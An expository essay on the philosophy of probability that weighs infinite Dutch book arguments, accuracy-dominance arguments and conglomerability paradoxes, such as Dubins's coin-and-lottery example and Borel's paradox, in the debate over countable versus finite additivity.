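Suppose that A and B are mutually exclusive and that the agent's price for a bet on "A or B" exceeds the sum of its prices for bets on A and on B by d. The opponent sells the agent a bet on "A or B" and buys from it a bet on A and a bet on B. The payoffs cancel in every state, so the agent loses d. If the price of "A or B" is too low, the opponent reverses the trades. Conversely, if the prices are finitely additive, each bet has an expected value of 0 for the agent, and so does any finite sum of bets. If such a sum were below −ε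 in every state, its expected value would be at most −ε rather than 0, so no finite Dutch book exists.

### A bet on every ticket

An agent that believes the infinite lottery is fair therefore has coherent prices. Adams and Williamson, however, let the opponent make infinitely many bets at once. The agent pays 1 for a bet that some ticket will win, and sells a bet on each ticket for 0. If ticket n wins, the agent collects 1 on the first bet and pays out 1 on ticket n, so it loses the 1 it paid at the start. The other bets pay nothing. The same trades produce a sure loss whenever countable additivity fails, and the loss equals the probability missing from the sum. In the partly fair draw, where number n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, the agent receives only 1/2 for all the bets it sells, so it loses 1/2.

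De Finetti knew of such books but, Regazzini reports, thought it misleading to use infinite families of bets to extend additivity to infinite families of events. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, cite his observation that an agent whose beliefs are only finitely additive cannot always regard a sum of infinitely many fair bets as fair. A sum of finitely many fair bets is fair because expected values add up. Extending this inference to infinitely many bets assumes a form of countable additivity, which is the point in dispute. The lottery holder would accept any finite part of the package but reject the whole, which it values at −1 because it can see that the whole amounts to paying 1 for nothing.

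This reply has some force, but why should the opponent be limited to finitely many bets? Stern and Kadane (2013) raise this question in *Coherence of countably many bets* with the plan of betting on heads until heads comes up. The plan is easy to describe, but no finite number of bets is sure to complete it. An agent that compares each offer separately with its own prices would also accept an infinite package without ever considering the package as a whole. The question is then whether losing to such a package is a sign of irrational beliefs.

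### McGee's coin-toss book

Vann McGee argued in 1999 that infinitely many bets can ruin a countably additive agent too. The agent in McGee's example believes that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent. Lopez-Wild sets out the bets in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*.

| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if toss 1 is heads | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | −1/2 + 3/2 = 1 |
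| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| 3 | 12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | −3 + 4 = 1 |
| 4 | 32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 80 if the first tails is on toss 4 | −4 + 5 = 1 |

From bet 2 on, bet n wins (n + 1)2ⁿ if the first tails is on toss n, and bet n + 1 loses the same amount. Each bet is favourable, with an expected value of 1, but together they lose 1 for certain. If toss 1 is tails, the agent wins 3 on bet 1 and loses 4 on bet 2. If the first tails is on toss 5, the agent loses 1 on bet 1, wins 192 on bet 5 and loses 192 on bet 6. If the coin never lands tails, the agent loses 1 on bet 1 and wins or loses nothing on the others.

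Hardly anyone would call it irrational to believe that a coin is fair. McGee concluded that when there can be infinitely many bets and no limit on the agent's gains or losses, "no rational plan of action is available". Richard Pettigrew inferred in 2020 that an infinite Dutch book is no evidence against the losing agent's beliefs.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that agents lose to infinitely many bets because they cannot bind themselves to a policy, and that such a loss is no evidence about whether their beliefs are rational. In their best-known example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she must leave Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she does better to take any given piece, since one piece cannot change whether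 the total is finite or infinite. Yet if she follows this reasoning for every piece, she loses Eden. If she could bind herself to a plan beforehand, she would settle on some large finite number of pieces. Otherwise she can make each decision rationally and still end up with a terrible result.

McGee's agent is in Eve's position. If it could stop after n bets, its expected gain would be n, so one more bet always looks worth taking. But if it takes them all, it loses 1.

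### Which infinite books should count

Supporters of countable additivity need a condition that allows the ticket book but excludes McGee's. Some condition is necessary anyway, because infinitely many bets may have no definite combined outcome. For example, if the agent buys a bet on A, sells it back, buys it again and so on forever, its total gain is undefined.

The loosest usable condition is that the total price and the agent's balance both converge. Stern and Kadane show that this condition allows far too many collections of bets. Suppose a countably additive agent gives positive probability to each of infinitely many exclusive events A₁, A₂, …, and let the stake on Aᵢ be (−1)ⁱ/(i·P(Aᵢ)). The prices of these bets form the series −1 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − …, which converges but has different sums when the terms are added in different orders. The opponent can therefore have the agent buy the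 bets in one order and sell them in another, choosing the orders so that the agent pays more than it receives. At most one of the events happens, so the payoffs cancel and the agent is sure to lose. Under this condition, an agent is safe only if it divides the possibilities into finitely many events whose probability can't be split further, so it could not even believe that a coin is fair and will be tossed forever.

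Limiting the final balance would not rule out McGee's book, which always ends at exactly −1. Adams required the sizes of the individual gains and losses to have a finite sum in every state. Stern and Kadane prove that under this condition prices on an algebra are coherent exactly when they are countably additive. They prove the same under a condition close to Williamson's, that the stakes multiplied by their probabilities have a finite sum. The ticket book meets both conditions, but McGee's meets neither, because from the second bet on, bet n exchanges a possible loss worth n for a possible gain worth n + 1, and these values grow without limit.

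Infinite betting therefore picks out countable additivity under some reasonable conditions. But an agent whose prices are safe from infinite Dutch books can't always price further events without becoming exploitable, whereas an agent whose prices are safe from finite Dutch books always can. Stern and Kadane give an example in which an agent considers a number strictly between 0 and 1, and prices only the events that the number is below 1/2, below 1/3, below 1/4 and so on. It sets each price 1/10 above the event's bound, at 0.6, 0.43, 0.35 and so on. No infinite book that meets Adams's condition can exploit these prices. But if the agent goes on to price all the events that it can build from these with "and", "or" and "not", some such book can exploit it whatever prices it adds. Howson's rule about infinite conjunctions had the same defect.

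### Freedman's bound and Lopez-Wild's repair

The statistician David Freedman gave another condition in lecture notes from 2003, which Lopez-Wild discusses. Let φₙ be the agent's running total on the first n bets. Freedman admits an infinite book if φₙ converges in every state and a single constant bounds |φₙ| for every n and every state. Under this condition too, there is a Dutch book against any agent whose beliefs are not countably additive. The running totals of the ticket book are always 0 or −1, so Freedman admits it. In McGee's book, φₙ is (n + 1)2ⁿ − 1 if the first tails is on toss n, and −1 otherwise. No constant bounds these amounts, so Freedman excludes the book.

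Lopez-Wild tries to explain why McGee's book should not count. Its running totals have expected values 1, 2, 3, …, but the whole book has an expected value of −1, so one cannot judge the whole by its finite parts. Lopez-Wild therefore admits only books that converge in mean, by which he means that the expected value of the running total φₙ tends to that of the whole book. The paper's main theorem is that such a Dutch book exists against a finitely additive agent exactly when its beliefs are not countably additive. Since the agent could avoid these losses by having countably additive beliefs, Lopez-Wild concludes that it is irrational not to have them.

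But the ticket book doesn't converge in mean. By the lottery holder's own beliefs, the bet on the whole lottery is worth exactly its price, and selling bets on the first n tickets has an expected cost of 0, because the probability that one of them wins is 0. So φₙ has an expected value of 0 for every n, while the whole book has an expected value of −1. The book therefore fails Lopez-Wild's condition, as McGee's does, and meets only Freedman's. It also fails the stricter textbook definition of convergence in mean, which requires the expected distance between φₙ and the limit to shrink to 0. For each n, the lottery holder is certain that the winning number is above n, and the distance is then 1, so the expected distance stays at 1.

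No finitely additive agent, whether countably additive or not, can lose to a Dutch book of fair bets that converges in mean. If each bet is fair by the agent's own prices, every φₙ has an expected value of 0. If the book converges in mean, the whole book also has an expected value of 0. But a book that loses at least ε in every state has an expected value of at most −ε. The main theorem is therefore false as Lopez-Wild states it. The mistake is to derive convergence in mean from Freedman's bound by the dominated convergence theorem, which can fail when probabilities are not countably additive. It fails for the earlier lottery that pays 1 if the winning number is at most n, and the ticket book is the same example with the sign reversed.

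A supporter of countable additivity can appeal to Freedman's condition that a book's running totals be bounded. Every merely finitely additive agent can lose to such a book, and no countably additive agent can. Lopez-Wild defends the bound on the practical ground that no real gambler has unlimited money. But no real gambler makes infinitely many bets either, so it is hard to see why practical limits should apply to the stakes and not to the number of bets. De Finetti's followers can also use Lopez-Wild's explanation of why McGee's book is harmless. In both books, the agent values the whole at less than the limit of what it thinks its finite parts are worth. If that explanation excuses the agent that believes in a fair coin, it seems to excuse the lottery holder too.

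### Strictly favourable bets

The ticket book may also prove too much. Easwaran points out in *Why Countable Additivity?* that Williamson's argument doesn't depend on the number of events being countable. It works just as well against a uniform belief about where a dart will land, so it supports complete additivity, which hardly anyone accepts.

Easwaran develops a remedy that Brian Skyrms suggested in 1992. Selling a bet for 0 is unattractive to an agent, because it gains nothing and might have to pay out 1. The remedy is to assume that the agent accepts only bets at a price strictly better than the one it thinks fair, so the opponent has to add a bonus to every bet. With countably many tickets, the opponent can still guarantee that the agent loses. If the bonus for the bet on ticket n is 1/3ⁿ, the bonuses add up to 1/2 and the agent pays out 1 on the winning ticket, so it loses 1/2 for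 certain.

In the dart case, the opponent would have to pay a bonus for each of uncountably many points, and uncountably many positive amounts have an infinite sum. Easwaran, like Williamson, requires the total money exchanged at the start to be finite, so the opponent can bet on only countably many points. If the dart lands anywhere else, the agent keeps its bonuses. Easwaran proves in general that, when bets are strictly favourable, Dutch books of this kind exist against agents that violate countable additivity but not against those that violate only complete additivity.

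This is a good answer to the charge that the betting argument has no natural stopping point, which Easwaran's comparative principle was also meant to answer. But the answer does not meet de Finetti's objection, because the agent must still accept infinitely many bets as a package. The bonuses even make the ticket book more like Eve's apple. Each further sale brings the lottery holder a sure bonus, with probability 0 of a payout, so it always has reason to sell one more, and only selling them all is bad.

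De Finetti and Savage both wanted to define an agent's beliefs by its preferences, so that being confident of rain is, roughly, being willing to pay a lot for a bet on it. *A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (Seidenfeld and Schervish 2022, first published in 1983) argues that three claims cannot all be true: the betting argument settles which beliefs are coherent, merely finitely additive beliefs are coherent, and an agent's preferences can be rational even if no prize has the same value for it in every state.

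The fair lottery helps show why the prizes matter. Suppose the only currency is a token that is worth 1/n to the agent if ticket n wins. The token is worth something in every state, but its expected value is 0, so the agent is indifferent between keeping it and giving it away. The agent would therefore not object to a single transaction that leaves it a token poorer in every state. The problem does not arise with money that has the same value in all states. But supposing that the agent has such a currency means assuming more about what it values, and de Finetti and Savage had hoped to assume very little about that.

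### Accuracy instead of money

Some philosophers would rather not base the rules of belief on gambling. In 1998 James Joyce, building on work by de Finetti, proposed an argument based on accuracy. The most popular measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which is the sum, over all propositions, of the squared difference between the agent's credence and the truth value (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). One set of credences dominates another if it has a lower, and therefore better, score in every state.

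Suppose an agent gives credence 0 to heads and 0 to tails. One of them will be true, so the agent's Brier score is 1 either way. Credences of 1/2 and 1/2 score 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 either way, so they dominate the original ones. De Finetti proved that, for any finite set of propositions, the credences that are not dominated under the Brier score are exactly the finitely additive ones. Joel Predd and colleagues extended this to a large class of other accuracy measures in 2009.

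In a fair lottery with k tickets, credence 0 in every ticket scores 1, while credence 1/k in each scores 1 − 1/k. The zeros are dominated, but by less and less as k grows. With infinitely many tickets they still score 1 whichever ticket wins, and now no rival dominates them. Let a rival give ticket n the credence qₙ. If ticket n wins, the rival's score is

1 − 2qₙ + (q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …).

A rival with credences qₙ beats the zeros on every ticket only if 2qₙ is greater than the sum of the squared credences for every n. This is impossible if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the qₙ must shrink towards 0, but the sum is a fixed positive number, so 2qₙ is smaller than it from some ticket on. With qₙ = 1/2ⁿ, for example, the sum is 1/3, and the rival scores 1/3 if ticket 1 wins, 5/6 if ticket 2 wins and 13/12 if ticket 3 wins. It does better than the zeros on the first two tickets and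 worse on all the others.

Schervish and colleagues prove that if an agent's expected total error and expected total score are finite, no rival set of forecasts has a better total score in every state. This holds even when there are infinitely many forecasts and the agent's beliefs are merely finitely additive. The theorem covers many scoring rules besides Brier's, and the rule can differ from one forecast to another as long as the rules do not become arbitrarily sensitive to small differences. They also construct a case without that limit in which a rival set of forecasts does better by more than 1.5 in every state.

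The ticket book therefore has no counterpart in accuracy. The lottery holder would have done better to decline the bets and lose nothing, but a forecaster must give a number for every ticket. Any set of numbers other than all zeros is less accurate than the zeros if certain tickets win.

### Choosing what to score

In *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, Mikayla Kelley (2020) studies how far the finite theorem extends to infinite sets of propositions. Credences are called "coherent" if they can be extended to a finitely additive probability. Kelley proves that for any incoherent credences in countably many propositions, some coherent credences do at least as well in every state and strictly better in some. If the incoherent credences have a finite score in every state, the coherent ones do better in all of them. When the propositions form a countable partition, like the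 tickets of the lottery, coherent credences are also never dominated. Credences in the cells of an infinite partition are coherent as long as they add up to no more than 1, so here accuracy supports finite additivity and nothing stronger.

The result can be very different for other sets of propositions. Suppose the lottery holder has credence 0 in each claim of the form "the winning number is at most N", for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If ticket m wins, the claims for N = m, m + 1, m + 2, … are all true, so the lottery holder's score is infinite. An agent that is certain ticket 7 will win is wrong about only finitely many of the claims, whichever ticket wins, so its score is always finite. Its credences therefore dominate the lottery holder's, even though it has no grounds for its certainty.

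Countable additivity does not prevent this. Kelley's other example, with the numbering shifted by one, gives "the winning number is at least N" the credence 1/√N. These credences shrink to 0 as N grows and come from a countably additive probability. If ticket m wins, the claims for all N above m are false, and the squared errors on them are 1/(m + 1), 1/(m + 2) and so on, which add up to infinity. Once again, being certain that ticket 7 wins does better in every state. Kelley and Neth prove in *Accuracy and Infinity* that if the agent has credences in everything it can build from these claims with "and", "or" and "not", the only coherent credences not dominated in the weaker sense (a rival never does worse and sometimes does better) are those that are certain of a particular winning number.

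Nobody thinks that rationality requires being certain of the winner before the draw. Kelley and Neth present the result as a dilemma for anyone who thinks every coherent set of prior credences is permissible. Such a person must either restrict which propositions an agent may have credences in or give up the rule against dominated credences, at least as it stands. The plain Brier score is therefore of little use in the dispute about additivity on such sets of propositions, since it rules out sensible beliefs whether they are countably or only finitely additive.

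One solution is to give later propositions less weight. Kelley describes a score by Walsh that multiplies the squared error on the i-th proposition by 1/2ⁱ. With this score, the credences that escape domination on a countable set are exactly the coherent ones, as in the finite case. If a finitely additive agent has credence c in a proposition, announcing q instead would raise its expected squared error by (q − c)². All the propositions after the n-th together can add at most 1/2ⁿ to the total in any state, so the expected total is the sum of the expected parts, even without countable additivity. The agent therefore expects every rival set of credences to do worse than its own. This means that every rival must do worse in at least one state and cannot dominate.

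The same limit on bets would protect the lottery holder there too. Under it, all the bets after the n-th could together change the balance by only a small amount in any state. The ticket book breaks this limit because, however many bets have been counted, the holder may still lose 1 on the rest.

Kelley and Neth point out, however, that many accuracy arguments for finite sets assume that all propositions count equally, and the weights violate that assumption. In a fair lottery it would be odd to care half as much about ticket 2 as about ticket 1, and de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it forces an agent to treat tickets unequally. But his followers need the weights only for sets like Kelley's, since the plain Brier score already does not rule out the lottery holder's credences in single tickets.

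*Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains* (Nielsen 2022) goes further, with two accuracy arguments that apply to sets of propositions of any size. These also support finitely additive credences. According to Kelley and Neth, Nielsen also drops the assumption that all propositions count equally when measuring inaccuracy.

### Conditional forecasts

Accuracy arguments do count against merely finitely additive beliefs if the agent also has to make conditional forecasts. In the partly fair draw, heads leads to the fair lottery, which gives each number probability zero, so each number's positive probability comes entirely from tails. The agent is therefore certain of tails conditional on any particular number, though its overall probability for tails is 1/2. Suppose it announces its overall forecast for tails and, for each n, a forecast for tails that is scored only if n wins. Schervish and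 colleagues compare its Brier scores with those of a rival that forecasts 3/4 throughout.

| | Overall forecast for tails | Forecast given each number | Score if heads | Score if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Rival | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The rival does better by 1/8 whatever happens. The agent is also vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book. The agent sells a bet on tails for 1/2 and, for each n, buys a bet on tails for 1 that is refunded unless n is the winning number. If the coin lands heads, the agent keeps the 1/2 but loses 1 on the bet for the winning number. If it lands tails, the agent pays out 1 on the bet it sold for 1/2 and breaks even on the bet for the winning number. The agent loses 1/2 either way, although only two of the bets take effect in any given outcome.

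Schervish and colleagues prove that both kinds of sure loss are possible whenever an agent's overall expectation lies outside the range of its expectations conditional on the cells of a countable partition. They had proved in 1984 that every merely finitely additive probability has such a partition, while countably additive probabilities have none. Their result for scores assumes that the scoring rules for the different cells are similar enough. If the forecast given n counted for only 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ as much as the overall forecast, no rival could be better by a fixed margin in every state.

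## When conditional beliefs disagree with the overall belief

The partly fair draw is troubling even if nobody bets on it. In that draw, heads leads to the fair lottery and tails to a draw in which n has probability 1/2ⁿ. An agent initially gives tails a probability of 1/2, but learning the winning number N makes it certain of tails, whatever the number is. Lester Dubins sent the example to de Finetti in a letter, and Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* starts from it.

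### The coin and the lottery

The calculation uses only finite additivity and Bayes' rule. "Heads and N = n" has probability 1/2 × 0 = 0, and "tails and N = n" has probability 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The probability of tails conditional on N = n is the second probability divided by their sum, which is 1 for every n. Even if N is a billion, which the tails draw almost never produces, the agent becomes certain of tails, because that number has a positive probability under tails and probability 0 under heads.

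A partition is a set of mutually exclusive events, called cells, that together cover every possibility. For example, the possible results of an experiment form a partition. A probability P is conglomerable in a partition if, for every event A, P(A) lies within the range of the probabilities of A conditional on the cells, including any limits they approach. In Dubins's example, the cells are "N = 1", "N = 2" and so on, and tails has probability 1 conditional on each of them. Conglomerability therefore requires P(tails) = 1.

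On a finite partition this cannot go wrong. If the cells are E₁, …, Eₖ, finite additivity gives

P(A) = P(A | E₁)P(E₁) + … + P(A | Eₖ)P(Eₖ).

The law of total probability makes P(A) a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, so P(A) lies within their range. Countable additivity extends the law to infinite lists of cells, because the probabilities of the parts of A in the different cells then add up to P(A) and the weights P(Eₙ) add up to 1. In Dubins's example, the weights add up to only 1/2. The other half of the probability belongs to the fair lottery and is not attached to any particular number.

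In an older example, which de Finetti credited to Paul Lévy, two tickets from separate fair lotteries lie face down. If the agent turns over the left ticket and sees the number k, it is certain that the right ticket is higher, because only finitely many numbers are no greater than k and together they have probability 0. If it turns over the right ticket first, it is certain that the left one is higher. The probability it gave beforehand to "the right ticket is higher" cannot be both 1 and 0, so it disagrees with the conditional beliefs in at least one of the two partitions. Each cell here has probability 0, so the conditional beliefs cannot be calculated by dividing one probability by another and must be assumed separately.

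### How large the disagreement can be

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, proved that merely finitely additive beliefs generally have this problem and measured its size. Yosida and Hewitt showed that every finitely additive probability consists of a countably additive part and a remainder. The weight of the remainder, β, is 0 for a countably additive probability, 1/2 for Dubins's example and 1 for the fair lottery.

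The gap between an event's overall probability and all its conditional probabilities in a countable partition cannot exceed β. Suppose that P(A) is greater than P(A | Eₙ) by more than b for every cell Eₙ. Multiplying by P(Eₙ) shows that the part of A in Eₙ has probability at most (P(A) − b)P(Eₙ), so the probabilities of these parts total at most P(A) − b. Together with "not A", the parts form another countable partition, whose probabilities total at most (1 − P(A)) + (P(A) − b) = 1 − b. But the countably additive part of P alone contributes 1 − β to the total for any countable partition, so b cannot exceed β, and there is no gap if β is 0.

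Schervish and colleagues also proved that some event and some countable partition bring the gap as close to β as one likes. For the fair lottery, this means that an agent can be nearly certain of something and know that it will soon be nearly certain of the opposite. Suppose the lottery gives multiples of m a probability of 1/m, for every m, and divide the numbers as follows:

| Cell | One number that is not a multiple of 100 | Some multiples of 100 | Probability of the cell |
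|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100, 300, 500, … | 1/200 |
| 2 | 2 | 200, 600, 1000, … | 1/400 |
| 3 | 3 | 400, 1200, 2000, … | 1/800 |

Continuing in this way puts every number in exactly one cell. Before the draw, the agent is 99% sure that the winning number is not a multiple of 100. If it then learns only which cell the number is in, it becomes certain that the number is a multiple of 100, because the cell's only non-multiple has probability 0. Using multiples of a million instead raises the initial confidence to 99.9999%. The general proof similarly sets aside an improbable event that divides into infinitely many pieces of positive probability, then groups each piece with a much less probable piece of the remaining possibilities. All the events in this example can be built from remainder classes and single numbers, so the problem does not depend on the Axiom of Choice.

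The theorem assumes that the agent's events form a σ-algebra, which means that the union of any infinite sequence of events is also an event, and that P takes infinitely many different values. The cells in the proof then all have positive probability. If P takes only finitely many values, Schervish and colleagues assume instead that P is defined for every set of states and that its conditional probabilities, including those given null events, fit together consistently. Some such condition is necessary. Suppose an agent has opinions only about finite sets of tickets, which it gives probability 0, and their complements, which it gives probability 1. In any infinite partition it can describe, every cell is finite, so an event of probability 1 contains some whole cells and an event of probability 0 misses some whole cells. This agent is therefore conglomerable, although it is merely finitely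 additive.

Schervish and colleagues also show that, for any finite set of partitions chosen in advance, there is a merely finitely additive probability that is conglomerable in all of them. But averaging two such probabilities can produce one that is not conglomerable in all of them. In Dubins's example, an agent that knew how the coin had landed could have conditional beliefs that agree with its overall beliefs. The conflict arises when the agent doesn't know how the coin landed and averages two sets of beliefs that would each be acceptable alone.

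### A foregone conclusion

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in a 1996 paper with that title. The agent knows that it will be certain of tails once it sees the number, and it expects to have reasoned correctly from true evidence, yet it is not certain now. Howson cites Jos Uffink's view that a probability certain to be revised downwards must have been too high to begin with. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle similarly requires an agent's present probability for an event, conditional on its future probability being p, to be p. An agent that is sure its future probability for tails will be 1 should therefore give tails probability 1 now.

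Adjusting the initial belief doesn't help unless the agent is certain of tails before the toss, which would be absurd for a fair coin. Even if the coin were so biased that tails had a probability of one in a million, the agent would still become certain of tails on seeing any number. So to satisfy Reflection, the agent has to give up either the fair lottery or the rule it uses to learn from the number.

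De Finetti accepted the conflict. He proposed betting on tails if N is at most some number k and on heads otherwise. With k = 10, this plan loses only if the coin lands tails and N is above 10, which has probability 1/2048. An agent that followed its conditional beliefs would bet on tails whatever N is, and would have only an even chance of winning. A larger k is always better, so there is no best plan, and as k grows without limit, the plan becomes "always bet on tails". De Finetti thought that such surprises occur whenever we pass from the finite to the infinite, and are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them".

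Howson calls this disingenuous, since de Finetti's plan doesn't explain how an even chance of tails can be consistent with certainty of tails given every number. A follower of de Finetti can answer that the step from "certain of tails given each number" to "certain of tails" uses the law of total probability for an infinite partition, and so assumes countable additivity. This answer worked fairly well against the infinite Dutch book but is less convincing here. The lottery holder could refuse an infinite package of bets, whereas Dubins's agent makes one observation and forms one new belief, which it foresaw and disagreed with. If the agent acts on both beliefs, the agent may even pay to avoid free information.

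In his 2014 paper, Howson kept the lottery and used the conflict with Reflection to argue that conditionalising on N is not a sound way to learn. One alternative in the spirit of de Finetti's plan is to update only on whether N is above 10. The agent's probability for tails becomes 1 if N is at most 10 and 1/1025 if N is higher. Weighted by the probabilities of the two cases, these values average to exactly 1/2, so the agent no longer foresees its belief shifting in one direction. But the agent must ignore the exact number it has seen, and the cut-off of 10 is arbitrary. Howson later called giving up conditionalisation "a strategy of despair", because Bayesians regard conditionalisation as the way to learn from experience.

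### Howson's weaker rule

In *Beyond finite additivity*, Howson attributes the disagreement to the lottery. His rule about countable lists of certainties makes the beliefs of Dubins's agent inconsistent, which he thinks is correct. He leaves open whether to adopt full countable additivity.

However, the rule prevents only the most extreme form of the paradox. Suppose the probability of each number n given heads is now a fixed fraction of its probability given tails, instead of 0. The probabilities given heads then sum to less than 1, and the remainder still belongs to no particular number. The probability of tails conditional on N is the same for every value of N, so the agent can calculate it in advance.

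| Probability of n given heads | Probability of tails before seeing N | Probability of tails given any N | Howson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | Forbids it |
| 1/1000 of 1/2ⁿ | 1/2 | 1000/1001 | Allows it |
| 1/2 of 1/2ⁿ | 1/2 | 2/3 | Allows it |
| 1/2ⁿ | 1/2 | 1/2 | Allows it |

Only the beliefs in the last row can be countably additive. In the middle two rows, every combination of a coin result and a number has positive probability. If the agent has opinions only about sets of these combinations, it is certain only that one of them will occur, so it satisfies Howson's rule trivially. Yet it knows that, whatever it sees, its probability for tails will rise from 1/2 to 2/3, or even to 99.9%. Howson might object that the draw after heads involves a hidden fair lottery, but his rule applies to that lottery only if the agent has opinions about it as a separate event.

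Uffink's complaint applies as much to a foreseen rise to 99.9% as to a foreseen rise to certainty. If Dubins's example is a reason to change the rules of probability, Howson's rule does not change them enough, because on a σ-algebra only countable additivity removes every such conflict. Howson also writes that failures of conglomerability are not impermissible just because they are counterintuitive. If that is right, the paradox gives little support to his rule either, and the case for it depends on his separate argument that an agent who is certain of each of infinitely many premises should be certain of whatever they entail.

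### Better chances for every ticket

Under Easwaran's comparative principle, no rival probability assignment may give every cell of a partition a higher probability. He defends it by comparing two lotteries that have the same tickets and one winner each. If every ticket were more likely to win the second lottery, every ticket-holder would prefer it, although it has no more winners than the first. Likewise, if exactly one of a set of competing hypotheses is true, no evidence should confirm them all.

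Dubins's agent violates the principle when it learns that the coin landed tails, because the probability of every number then doubles, from 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ to 1/2ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, this is the same doubling that takes the probability of tails from 1/2 to 1 when the agent learns N:

P(N = n | tails) / P(N = n) = P(tails | N = n) / P(tails).

So if every number would make tails more likely, tails would make every number more likely. Easwaran described conglomerability as similar to his comparative principle but distinct from it. In *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, Stewart and Nielsen (2021) relate the two for countable partitions whose cells all have positive probability. A probability is disintegrable in such a partition if it obeys the law of total probability there for every event. They prove that the comparative principle holds in the partition exactly when the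 probability is disintegrable in it, and that either condition implies conglomerability.

The comparative principle and the law of total probability each hold in a partition exactly when the probabilities of its cells add up to 1. If they add up to less, the law fails for the event that contains every state. If they add up to 1, the probabilities of the parts of A and the parts of "not A" together also add up to 1, so neither set of parts can have a total below the probability of the event it makes up.

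Conglomerability in a single partition requires less. Stewart and Nielsen show this with a variant of Dubins's example in which tails still gives n a probability of 1/2ⁿ, but heads gives n that probability multiplied by (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1). The probability of tails conditional on N = n is then 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 for n = 1, 3/4 for n = 2, and approaches 1/2 as n grows. The overall probability of tails, 1/2, is therefore at the lower end of the range, which conglomerability allows. Stewart and Nielsen prove that every other event also meets the requirement. But the probabilities of the numbers add up to only about 0.63, so the comparative principle fails.

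This agent still knows that any number it sees will make it at least slightly more confident of tails. Conglomerability for events therefore does not exclude every foregone conclusion. Requiring conglomerability for the expected values of payoffs as well does exclude them all, as Stewart and Nielsen show with a theorem from Dubins (1975), *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the coin lands tails and 0 if it lands heads, minus 1/2ᴺ either way. Given any particular value of N, the ticket has an expected value of exactly 1/2. Before the agent sees the number, the expected value is only about 0.32.

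Stewart and Nielsen conclude that Easwaran's argument should have little force for anyone who already accepts failures of conglomerability, since its premise is even stronger than conglomerability in any given partition. Either requirement is equivalent to countable additivity when imposed on all countable partitions. An argument whose premise is equivalent to its conclusion can still be useful if the premise is more obvious, and the ticket-holders may persuade someone who is not troubled by predictable changes of belief. But the argument adds little evidence against Dubins's agent beyond the failure of conglomerability, because both objections are about the same two ratios.

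### Uncountable partitions

De Finetti's followers reply that countably additive beliefs have the same problem on larger partitions. If a partition has uncountably many cells, all but countably many of them must have probability 0. Conditional probabilities on those cells can't be defined as ratios, since the ratio would be 0/0, so we need to define them another way.

De Finetti and Dubins treat conditional probability as basic. For every non-empty event B, including a null event, the agent has a finitely additive probability P(· | B) that gives B itself probability 1. These probabilities obey a product rule:

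P(A and C | B) = P(C | B) × P(A | B and C), whenever B and C can both be true.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane use this account in *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2017) to extend the 1984 theorem to larger infinities. They prove that if a probability violates additivity at an uncountable size κ, its conditional probabilities disagree with it in some partition with at most κ cells. The theorem assumes that there are enough events and that κ is not a weakly inaccessible cardinal. A uniform belief about where a dart will land is countably additive but violates additivity at the size of the continuum. It is therefore conglomerable in every countable partition but, under these assumptions, not in every uncountable one.

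In Borel's paradox, a point is chosen uniformly from the surface of a globe. Half of the surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability that the point is in this band is 1/2. The globe, leaving out the poles, can be divided into the great circles that pass through both poles. If the agent learns which circle the point is on, it seems natural to treat all parts of that circle alike. But only a third of the circle's length is within 30 degrees of the equator, so the agent's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 whichever circle it learns about. The agent could avoid this by giving more weight to the parts of each circle near the equator, but the same circle also belongs to families of great circles that meet at other pairs of points, and the weights needed are different for each family.

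Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that this also weakens Easwaran's repair of the betting argument, which relied on the agent accepting only strictly favourable bets. Suppose the agent buys a bet on the band for 0.49 and, for each great circle, sells a bet on the band for 0.34 that is cancelled unless the point is on that circle. Given its beliefs, every price is favourable, but it loses 0.15 for certain. The infinite sum of bonuses that protected it from an uncountable Dutch book doesn't help, because every conditional bet except one is cancelled.

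Andrei Kolmogorov's account of conditional probability avoids the conflict by defining the probabilities conditional on all the cells of a partition together and requiring their weighted average to equal the overall probability. (With uncountably many cells, the average is an integral.) When the partition consists of the circles through the poles, the parts of each circle near the equator get more weight, so the band has a conditional probability of 1/2. But suppose the agent redraws the lines of latitude so that one of these circles becomes the new equator, and then learns that the point's new latitude is zero. By symmetry, all parts of the circle now have equal weight, so the probability of the original band is 1/3. In both cases the agent learns that the point is on the same circle, but its conditional probability depends on which other facts it might have learned instead.

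For any two given partitions of the evidence, such disagreements occur only on a set of results with probability 0. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane cite their 1986 example in which disagreements occur with positive probability once there are uncountably many quantities. Kolmogorov's account also does not always supply a full set of conditional beliefs. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane discuss a standard counterexample in which the conditional probability of each event exists, but the probabilities of different events can't be combined into a probability distribution for each cell. Supporters of countable additivity also can't treat this account as neutral because, as Seidenfeld and colleagues observe, it already assumes countable additivity.

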